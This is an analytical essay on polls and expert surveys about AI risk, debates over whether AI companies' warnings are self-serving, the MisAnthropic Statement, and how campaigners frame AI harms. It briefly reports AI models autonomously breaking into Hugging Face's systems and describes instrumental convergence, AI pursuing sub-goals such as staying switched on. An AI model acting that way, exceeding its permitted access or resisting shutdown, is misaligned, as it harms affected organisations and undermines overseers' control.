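All these polls measure concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about a subject. Salience is how high they rank it among all issues. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that AI combines high concern with very low salience, and that people who work in AI vastly overestimate how much everyone else cares. As evidence, they say that about 0.5% of Americans name AI or technology as the most important issue in Gallup's polls.

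Gallup's own figures support them. Each month it asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts "advancement of computers/technology" at 1% in April, August and September 2026, and at less than half a percent in March, May, June and July. Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so a true figure near half a percent would produce this mix of results.

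In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Most of the 73% who told Quinnipiac that month that they were concerned about human survival would therefore name something else first, if they named AI at all.

Gallup's category is an imperfect measure of AI's salience. It covers all technology, which inflates the AI figure, but it may miss people who fear that AI will take their jobs and answer "unemployment". Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most people in the category are thinking of mundane matters such as a data centre near their home. That is plausible, because data centres featured in several big races before the midterm elections, but Gallup's published total doesn't show what people had in mind.

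The September figure also comes too early to show the full effect of that month's warnings. Gallup began interviewing on 1 September, a week before Coxon resigned. If the poll ran as late in the month as July's, which ended on the 19th (Gallup, 2026), some respondents may have heard about him. According to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities for the midterms seven weeks after his resignation, so the warnings had not made AI the top priority by then.

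In October 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or of not having enough money for the future, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The survey asks people how afraid they are of each thing separately, so its ranking shows levels of concern rather than which worries come to mind first. When Gallup lets people raise a subject themselves, 13 times as many mention the cost of living as mention technology.

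Congressional staff have noticed that voters rarely bring up AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 6% of senior staff on Capitol Hill expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important midterm issues, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician who believes this can agree with voters about AI and still prioritize the cost of living.

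An issue can matter politically even when few people name it as the top problem. Abortion and crime also stood at 1% in Gallup's September table, and both matter in American elections. A small group can have a lot of influence if its members vote on one subject or give money to campaigns. Salience can also rise quickly. In the Metaculus forecasting question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, 96 forecasters together expected 11.7% of Americans to name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028, slightly above immigration's level in September 2026. One reason they listed against such a rise was that technology had stayed below half a percent through three years of rapid progress.

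### What AI researchers say

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that polls people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. In its 2023 survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of the survey's respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

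Wording affects experts' answers too. When AI Impacts asked other researchers about extinction caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. This and the first figure can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The researchers were evidently giving rough impressions.

AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. It therefore can't show their reactions to the Hugging Face breach, which happened 19 months later, or to the warnings of September 2026.

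In the second half of 2024, Pew asked the public and 1,013 experts similar questions. It found the experts through the programmes of AI conferences and published the comparison in April 2025.

| Pew's question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
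| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

Experts were much more hopeful than the public and less worried about nearly everything in the table except inaccurate information. They may understand the technology better, or they may be inclined to think well of their own work. Either way, these figures count against the idea that people become more alarmed the closer they get to AI, which the resignations and the letters from company staff might suggest.

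Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and asked more directly about catastrophe. Two-thirds were academics, about 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were "generally overstated", and 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

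If the same people answered both of the first two questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, since someone can take a danger seriously and still think other people exaggerate it. But a journalist could cite this survey to report either that three-quarters of experts are concerned about catastrophe or that over two-fifths think the danger is exaggerated.

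Field was especially interested in whether experts knew the ideas behind the warnings. One of these is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term. (The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, but the detailed results don't support that.) By comparison, just 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

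People who knew these ideas were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation for instrumental convergence was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. AI safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry about the risk, and most of those in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the study. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the terms, and some sceptics may not have read the literature on alignment because they find its premise implausible.

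To find out whether arguments change minds, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. Three were warnings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment;
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us";
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI.

The fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which served as a baseline. Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Russell's excerpt was the best received. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have missed quite a large effect and doesn't show that experts can't be persuaded.

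### Why the experts disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, try to find out which beliefs divide people who argue about AI in public. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast rather than survey responses. They used several language models to break the interviews down into conclusions and the premises behind them, and to label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. They then compared optimists with pessimists, including guests who had never met.

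On existential risk, the guests mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as filters block spam. Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance, and that permanent safety would require software to run without a single bug for a century or more.

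Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, says its users become less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that relief from an artificial partner is a good that people should want. Another study of loneliness would not settle their disagreement. On existential risk, by contrast, better evidence could in principle bring the two sides closer, though the most decisive evidence would be a catastrophe.

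This gives some support to Bristow and colleagues' suggestion that disputes over extinction are largely about probability. But Lex Fridman chooses his guests, many of them because they have strong or unusual views. The models also had to infer unstated premises, which occurred in the arguments for 76% of conclusions. Value judgements were left unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the finding that values matter little in the dispute about extinction depends partly on how well the models inferred them. Koçak and colleagues had two people check the results for 30 speakers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

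### Do signatories speak for their field?

An open letter records only the people who agree with it. A list of 300 or even 30,000 names can therefore show that some respected researchers are concerned, but not what share of researchers are. Organisers also invite well-known people whom they expect to agree, which makes the most prominent signatories the least representative.

Surveys at least record disagreement, but they suffer from self-selection too. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Roughly 85 respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone who didn't respond disagreed, the true share among those invited would be only 8%, and if they all agreed, it would be 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey results don't show where the true share lies between them. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety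 may have been more willing to reply.

Some of the letters are also easier to agree with than others. Many researchers could probably accept the Statement on AI Risk, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably call preventing it a priority. The surveys give much less reason to think that most researchers would support a moratorium or a ban on superintelligence. Even signatories of the pause letter often had doubts about the pause when two students interviewed them in 2023.

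The low signing rates for *Pacing the Frontier* don't show what researchers who didn't sign it think. A pollster could learn more by showing a letter's exact text to a random sample of researchers, asking whether they would sign it, and following up with those who don't reply.

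## Are warnings from AI companies self-serving?

In Politico's September 2026 poll, 26% of Americans thought AI executives' warnings were marketing. Published critics make at least three separate accusations, often in the same paragraph. They say the warnings advertise AI by making it sound powerful, that companies want rules that would burden their rivals, and that talk of safety wins companies trust they haven't earned through their conduct.

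A warning can be sincere even if it benefits the person who gives it. A locksmith who mentions burglaries in your street hopes to sell you a lock, but the burglaries may be real, and you can check the police figures. Similarly, an executive's profit from a warning is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove the warning false. The British politician Darren Jones took this view when he called for a treaty on superintelligence. He wrote that the debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in "either way", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

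The accusations still matter, because much of what outsiders know about advanced AI comes from the companies.

| Accusation | Expected if it is true | Expected from a sincere speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings advertise the product | They begin when there is something to sell and stop when they become expensive | They began before there was a product and continue at a cost |
| Companies want rules that burden rivals | Support for rules that are easy for the company and hard for others | Support for rules that restrict the company at least as much as anyone else |
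| The warnings win unearned trust | Safety promises that the company drops when they become costly | Promises it keeps at a cost, and outside checks it can't dismiss |

### Do the warnings advertise the product?

Anthropic and OpenAI both spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in initial public offerings (IPOs). Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, argued at GZERO Media in September that this gave them a reason to make their models sound all-powerful. He added that a slower race would also suit them, because both were having trouble financing and building data centres. He thought the risks were real but that AI leaders exaggerated them, some strategically and others without realising it. He expected crises, such as a wave of AI-assisted hacking, but not the end of civilisation.

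The timing fits his argument. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO in June and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October. Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace between the filing and the target listing date. On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

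But the warnings are much older than the share sales. Sam Altman said in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that people could misuse AI on a grand scale. *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), a column in the conservative outlet *The Blaze*, cites an episode from 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director and the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. The columnist counts this as a false alarm because GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization", but OpenAI's stated fears were much smaller than that. The episode is a fair reason to ask for evidence about each new model, but it is poor evidence that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares seven years later.

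A company that issues warnings only to sell its products should stop when they start to hurt its business. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to block their development of AI models. The groups used executives' own statements to argue that the companies knew of the danger, including Altman's 2015 remark and Amodei's 2025 suggestion of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). According to Fortune (2026), one of Amodei's critics told an audience in August that Amodei had fuelled the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres. If so, the warnings have been bad advertising, at least to voters, though they might still impress investors.

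The best evidence that the warnings serve the company's interests is in Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees share sales. Mint reported that the filing described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. Amodei wants the law to set a speed limit on the same process. He may believe that it is both dangerous and profitable, and the two positions are consistent. But his warning that AI is improving itself too fast for safety also gives investors reason to think that the cycle is working.

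Other critics think the warnings help companies by changing the subject. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls them a misdirection play and complains that chief executives talk as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), saying that people were talking about existential risk again while giving less priority to present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people. This argument adds a motive to the distraction claim by explaining why a company might welcome talk of existential risk. But Amodei and Altman also drew attention to the summer's break-ins, which were embarrassing present-day harms.

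The share sales explain the timing and tone of some warnings better than they explain why executives warn at all. Amodei published his second essay on pacing on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's IPO.

### Would the rules burden rivals?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) rejected this in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. He thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the accusation was convenient for accelerationists and some of Anthropic's competitors. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, saying that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily follow.

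Several writers took up his argument after Amodei's September essay. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicted that onerous rules would strangle new companies. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused Amodei and Altman of wanting a duopoly, and reported that Vice President JD Vance had asked why the largest frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them. It's a good question, but we can't infer a company's motive from the request alone, because a company would ask for regulation whether it wanted to shut out competitors or feared a race it couldn't leave on its own.

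Amodei called for regulation "that targets all US frontier AI companies". This would presumably not cover a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model. A start-up that trains its own frontier model already has to spend so much on computing power that the cost of an audit is unlikely to stop it. This weakens the popular argument that compliance costs would shut out start-ups.

The argument that these warnings are self-serving is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the model. *The American Conservative* says these may be the greatest long-term threat to companies such as Anthropic that keep their models closed. If a law required every developer to be able to switch its models off, Anthropic could comply fairly easily, but an open-weight developer couldn't recall the copies on other people's computers, so the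 law would remove a competitor. Anyone afraid of losing control of AI would also want such a law early on, so support for it is consistent with either self-interest or sincere concern.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei believes what he writes. But he objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because the company wants the government to require everyone to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already follows. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way, and notes that Amodei's fears were not strong enough to make him delay the IPO.

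Karpf focuses on Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in each AI company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned the same, the money would have to come from people invested in the company. He thinks the result would look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

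*The American Conservative* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is enough to pay the evaluators well, but the money comes from Anthropic, which is the arrangement Karpf feared. The magazine also objects to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are indirect and don't show that METR has ever softened a finding, but a regulator choosing an auditor would normally want to avoid them.

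Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei wrote in the same essay that regulation was the most effective way to slow the pace, because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. Amodei's second essay, as summarised in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), proposed that government agencies or organisations they license should test models, and that the government should be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. This is close to the "adversarial force of government regulation" that Karpf asks for in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). They still differ over penalties, since Karpf wants to hold companies liable when their products hack websites and to fine them heavily.

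A company's draft law is better evidence of its motives than its chief executive's essay. In the autumn someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Through federal preemption, it would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, thought that its wording could keep states from blocking dangerous systems and that the bill made it extremely hard for the federal government to block them. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

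Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved state liability law. He said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. He also promised to revise the wording on preemption. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied. Anthropic had always said that Congress should override state laws only with a very strong federal standard, and he did not think the draft provided one.

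Sacks and Calvin make nearly opposite complaints. Sacks says Anthropic wants rules too strict for others to follow, while Calvin thinks it offered rules too weak to restrain itself. The leaked bill supports Calvin much more than Sacks. It gives some reason to think the company protects its own freedom when it writes rules, but little reason to think it exaggerates the danger in order to crush start-ups.

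### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November 2026, accuses Anthropic of not having earned its reputation. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after an IPO that raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

The signatories of the three-sentence statement say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though it warns that such AI could put too much power in a few hands or become uncontrollable. They say the company uses its safety image to court investors, employees and the public, but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people should resist its "reckless attempt to amass power", which they say it presents as benefiting everyone.

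The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, has described its own role inconsistently. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined" a coalition. In a newsletter six days later, *AISN #86*, it said it had led the statement. The newsletter also reported more than 1,000 signatories, up from 92 on the first day. Anyone can sign through a form on the website, so the first list is more informative than the later total.

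The people on that list agree on little else. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, singled out Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. Leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful models, also signed. So did the head of the Authors Guild, the founder of Tech Justice Law and a former head of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. The text contains several complaints, so someone who wants AI to advance faster can sign because of the "self-serving regulation", while someone who wants it to stop can sign because of the race.

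The best-supported charge is that Anthropic weakened its pledges. In February 2026, Mint reported, the company changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. It removed a commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. One argument for such a change is that a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and does little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety called this a vicious cycle in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, because weaker commitments speed up the race, and a faster race gives companies another reason to weaken their commitments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". She had always thought the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots.

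The word "quietly" is harder to defend, because reporters covered the February change and the Center for AI Safety itself discussed it at the time. The word fits better with Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document to comply with the law on frontier models, one with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

Anthropic's own filing supports what the signatories say about the race to self-improving AI. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The Center for AI Safety goes further in its newsletter, saying that Anthropic has advanced self-improvement "more aggressively than any other company", but it would need comparable figures from OpenAI and Google to establish that. Max Tegmark, a signatory, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast "in private" to prospective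 investors of their competitive advantage. But the filing was public by the time of the IPO, so Anthropic says both things openly, though to different audiences.

The evidence on lobbying is the most mixed. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while claiming to support oversight. But companies often ask for changes to bills they broadly support, and Anthropic did endorse SB 53. The allegation therefore depends on what Anthropic asked legislators to remove, which Mint's account doesn't include. The leaked federal bill is the clearest example of what the signatories had in mind.

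### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not immediately respond to *The National*. Amodei had already answered many of the same points in an exchange with Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company something:

- its support for SB 53 and for controls on chip exports;
- a delay to its Mythos model, and strict filters against biological misuse;
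- its refusal to sell to companies based in China;
- its dispute with the US Defense Department over restrictions on military use of its models;
- a 5% stock contribution to a fund for the public benefit.

Calvin's list included the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on automating AI research. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as a result of misconfigured tests, a claim it later walked back.

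Amodei pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item on his list. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had been costly and did not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme", though he believed other considerations had forced Anthropic into several of them. Costly acts are usually good evidence of sincerity, but they are weaker evidence when the reputation they build is worth so much. If an image of responsibility added even 1% to Anthropic's valuation, it would be worth $15 billion to shareholders.

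Calvin also cites a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". This makes the company's sincerity very hard to test, because if staying ahead is part of its safety plan, Anthropic can justify almost any commercial decision as a safety measure, including a larger model or a bigger computing deal. A sceptic would need to see what the company does when safety would mean giving up its lead.

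In one possible example, Amodei's second essay says that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company no longer promises to make such delays, but apparently made this one anyway. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the model would otherwise have been ready. Access for outside testers would help, but the record of such access is uneven. City AM cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, while the British government said that the institute and Anthropic continued to work closely together.

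### Why others in the AI safety community did not sign

The Center for AI Safety says in its newsletter that organisations in the field have criticised Anthropic relatively little because they depend on it. The centre says Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety "ecosystem" and are "roughly its sole funder", so people keep quiet for fear of losing grants or jobs. The company's co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their equity, and the centre expects these donations to increase their influence.

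These are the organiser's claims, and the one about funding seems exaggerated. Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn have long been major donors to the field. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, were both early investors in Anthropic, so the field's funding does have ties to the company, but Anthropic's leaders are not the only donors. The centre names nobody who stayed silent out of fear, but such people would be unlikely to admit it, so the lack of names is weak evidence either way.

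Some people had their own reasons not to sign. The centre acknowledges that many people who want the most careful developer to reach superintelligence first believe that this is Anthropic. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture inadequate but stronger than those of its rivals, and says OpenAI's problems "clearly run deeper". Someone who agrees with him could accept most of the statement and still worry that singling out Anthropic makes its competitors look safer. The organisers respond in their preamble that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

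A year earlier, Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, made a version of the signatories' argument that doesn't assume anyone is lying. Albergotti reports that Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned, but thought this made the company's mission hypocritical. He argued that by building AI while warning about it, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

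### People who left

Warnings from people who have given up a job or money are harder to explain as marketing. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and later pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The Dossier finds it suspicious that Amodei agreed with him instead of condemning him. But Coxon had accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and a company is unlikely to arrange such an accusation just before selling its shares. *The Blaze* objects more persuasively that alarm about AI has become a route to celebrity and political influence, so someone who resigns may gain in other ways. But it also mentions that Coxon withdrew from a planned appearance with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, which someone seeking political celebrity might have kept.

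David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, had led the writing of the safety reports it published with each major launch, so he knew what the company told the public and what lay behind it. He said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules would fail without a change of culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz notes that Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk. His departure therefore adds little to the case that AI could kill everyone, but it strongly supports the complaint that a company's safety publications can inspire more trust than its practices deserve.

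Some of the evidence didn't depend on anyone at an AI company speaking up. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and OpenAI revealed only days later that its models were responsible, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. A company seeking publicity from the attack would normally have announced it first.

### What opponents of the warnings stand to gain

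People who reject the warnings also have interests. In July 2026, more than 50 companies signed an open letter arguing that open-weight models are essential to American leadership in AI. The Center for AI Safety thought the signatories were responding to government concern about open-weight models from China. Companies that release open-weight models, or build products on them instead of paying for closed ones, would lose money if the government restricted these models. The signatories may be right that restrictions would help China or leave a few American companies in control. Their argument, like Amodei's, should be checked rather than dismissed because of their motives.

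The same goes for some signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Joseph Jacks founded the firm OSS Capital, and Wolf's company depends on people sharing open models. These interests don't make them wrong about the Responsible Scaling Policy, which anyone can read.

The Trump administration has a political interest in dismissing the danger because AI has been a major driver of recent American economic growth, as the Associated Press notes. And the critic who complained in August that Amodei had turned the public against AI was worried about the effect on business.

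The rules a critic would accept instead can help show whether regulatory capture is the critic's main concern. Someone who fears that Anthropic will write the law to suit itself should want a law that Anthropic would dislike. Karpf does. He wants strict liability and heavy fines for every company, including the one he considers the least bad. *The Blaze* accepts that AI poses real risks and says Americans should demand safer systems, but it doesn't want governments to decide how fast developers can work. The Dossier mainly defends the freedom to build without permission, which would benefit Anthropic and OpenAI as well as small competitors.

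## Can advocates campaign against both kinds of harm together?

Bereaved parents, AI ethics researchers and people who fear extinction all distrust AI companies but want different things from them. Campaigners for AI laws therefore have to choose whether to lead with the risk of extinction, harms to users, or both.

### Leading with extinction

Many campaigners talk about extinction because they fear it most, and some of their demands make little sense without that risk. For example, a ban on superintelligence would leave today's chatbots on sale, so what those chatbots tell teenagers can't justify the ban.

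Warnings about extinction also get attention. According to Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, fear is the simplest kind of story, and talk of existential risk after Jacob Coxon's resignation spread further than even experienced commentators would have predicted.

The argument can persuade people who have time to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Attendees estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none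 raised them.

The survey's respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% of them already considered existential risk from AI a global priority. The survey had no comparison group, and it measured beliefs just after the event rather than anything people did later.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology founder new to AI safety, argues mainly against leading with extinction risk. The founder praises the campaign group ControlAI, whose three-person team used the risk of extinction to win public support for safety measures from more than a hundred parliamentarians. Getting the wider public to act is harder. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew only about 300 people. In the same period, a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures, and the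 project did not go ahead.

Signing a petition is easier than travelling to a protest, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, unlike somebody marching against superintelligence in London, the townspeople could see what they stood to lose and knew who could prevent the loss.

### What message tests have found

Two message tests support the founder's view. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. People answered 15 questions, each showing four messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling each time. The researchers could work out from these answers how strongly people preferred each message. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas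 an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Adults under 25 were slightly more receptive and ranked them fourth.

People compared messages with one another, so some theme had to rank last, and the test can't show that a warning of extinction leaves people unmoved. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its average. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" did this to the mental health theme.

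The messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner could therefore talk about catastrophic risk without mentioning extinction. Jobs may be a weaker theme than they seem, because people in focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely saw politics as the solution, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

The second test was a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. In March 2026 it had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. According to its founder, environmental harms scored highest, at 100, followed by job loss at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and extinction at 14. These scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed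 a real petition for AI regulation, which makes this better evidence about behaviour than the American test.

The extinction theme did badly in both countries, but the ranking of the other themes depends on which ones the researchers included. Jobs did best in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but came well behind the environment in the British test. Social Change Lab had warned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment might not mobilise anyone outside it.

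Claims that the public is tiring of these warnings have weaker support. The founder, citing the Seismic Foundation, a campaign organisation, says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite its research among polls showing that concern has held steady at around 60%. The difference may come from how the questions were worded. YouGov has since found that fear of extinction is rising among American liberals.

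### Making a distant danger feel close

If people ignore extinction because it feels remote, campaigners could try to make it feel closer instead of changing the subject. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this with AI. Its experiments concerned cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, so they offer only indirect evidence about warnings of extinction.

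Participants first answered questions about their lives. The system then wrote the start of a story in which the danger affected them. In the science experiment, for example, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. Participants continued the story, and the system suggested phrases when they paused. One comparison group read a story by an expert on the same subject, while another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

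The table gives the average differences in standard deviations.

| Effect of the personalised story | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the risk, compared with the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness of the risk, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
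| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

Personalised stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but changed people's policy views much more on satellites. The researchers had expected this because satellite security is less polarising. People who knew little about a subject generally changed their views more, as they did at Harvard.

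Extinction may be harder to personalise than either of these subjects. Most people can imagine a day without navigation or phones, and what they would do next. A campaign that used AI to write frightening stories about people's own deaths would also invite accusations of manipulation.

### Leading with harms to users

The founder would rather begin with harms that people can already see. The model is the case of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram had shown her before she died. A coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death. Public discussion moved from bad content to platform design, and Britain passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the material Molly saw. The government has since extended the act to chatbots. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament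 refused.

The founder hopes that AI will follow the same path. A parent who first worries about an AI companion may learn why its developer can't make it reliably safe, and then ask whether more powerful systems have the same problem.

The British example supports only part of this. One child's death helped to produce a broad law that survived strong opposition, but the law covers what people encounter online, not how companies train or contain frontier models. Campaigners who start with child safety may win good laws on that issue without winning any on other harms.

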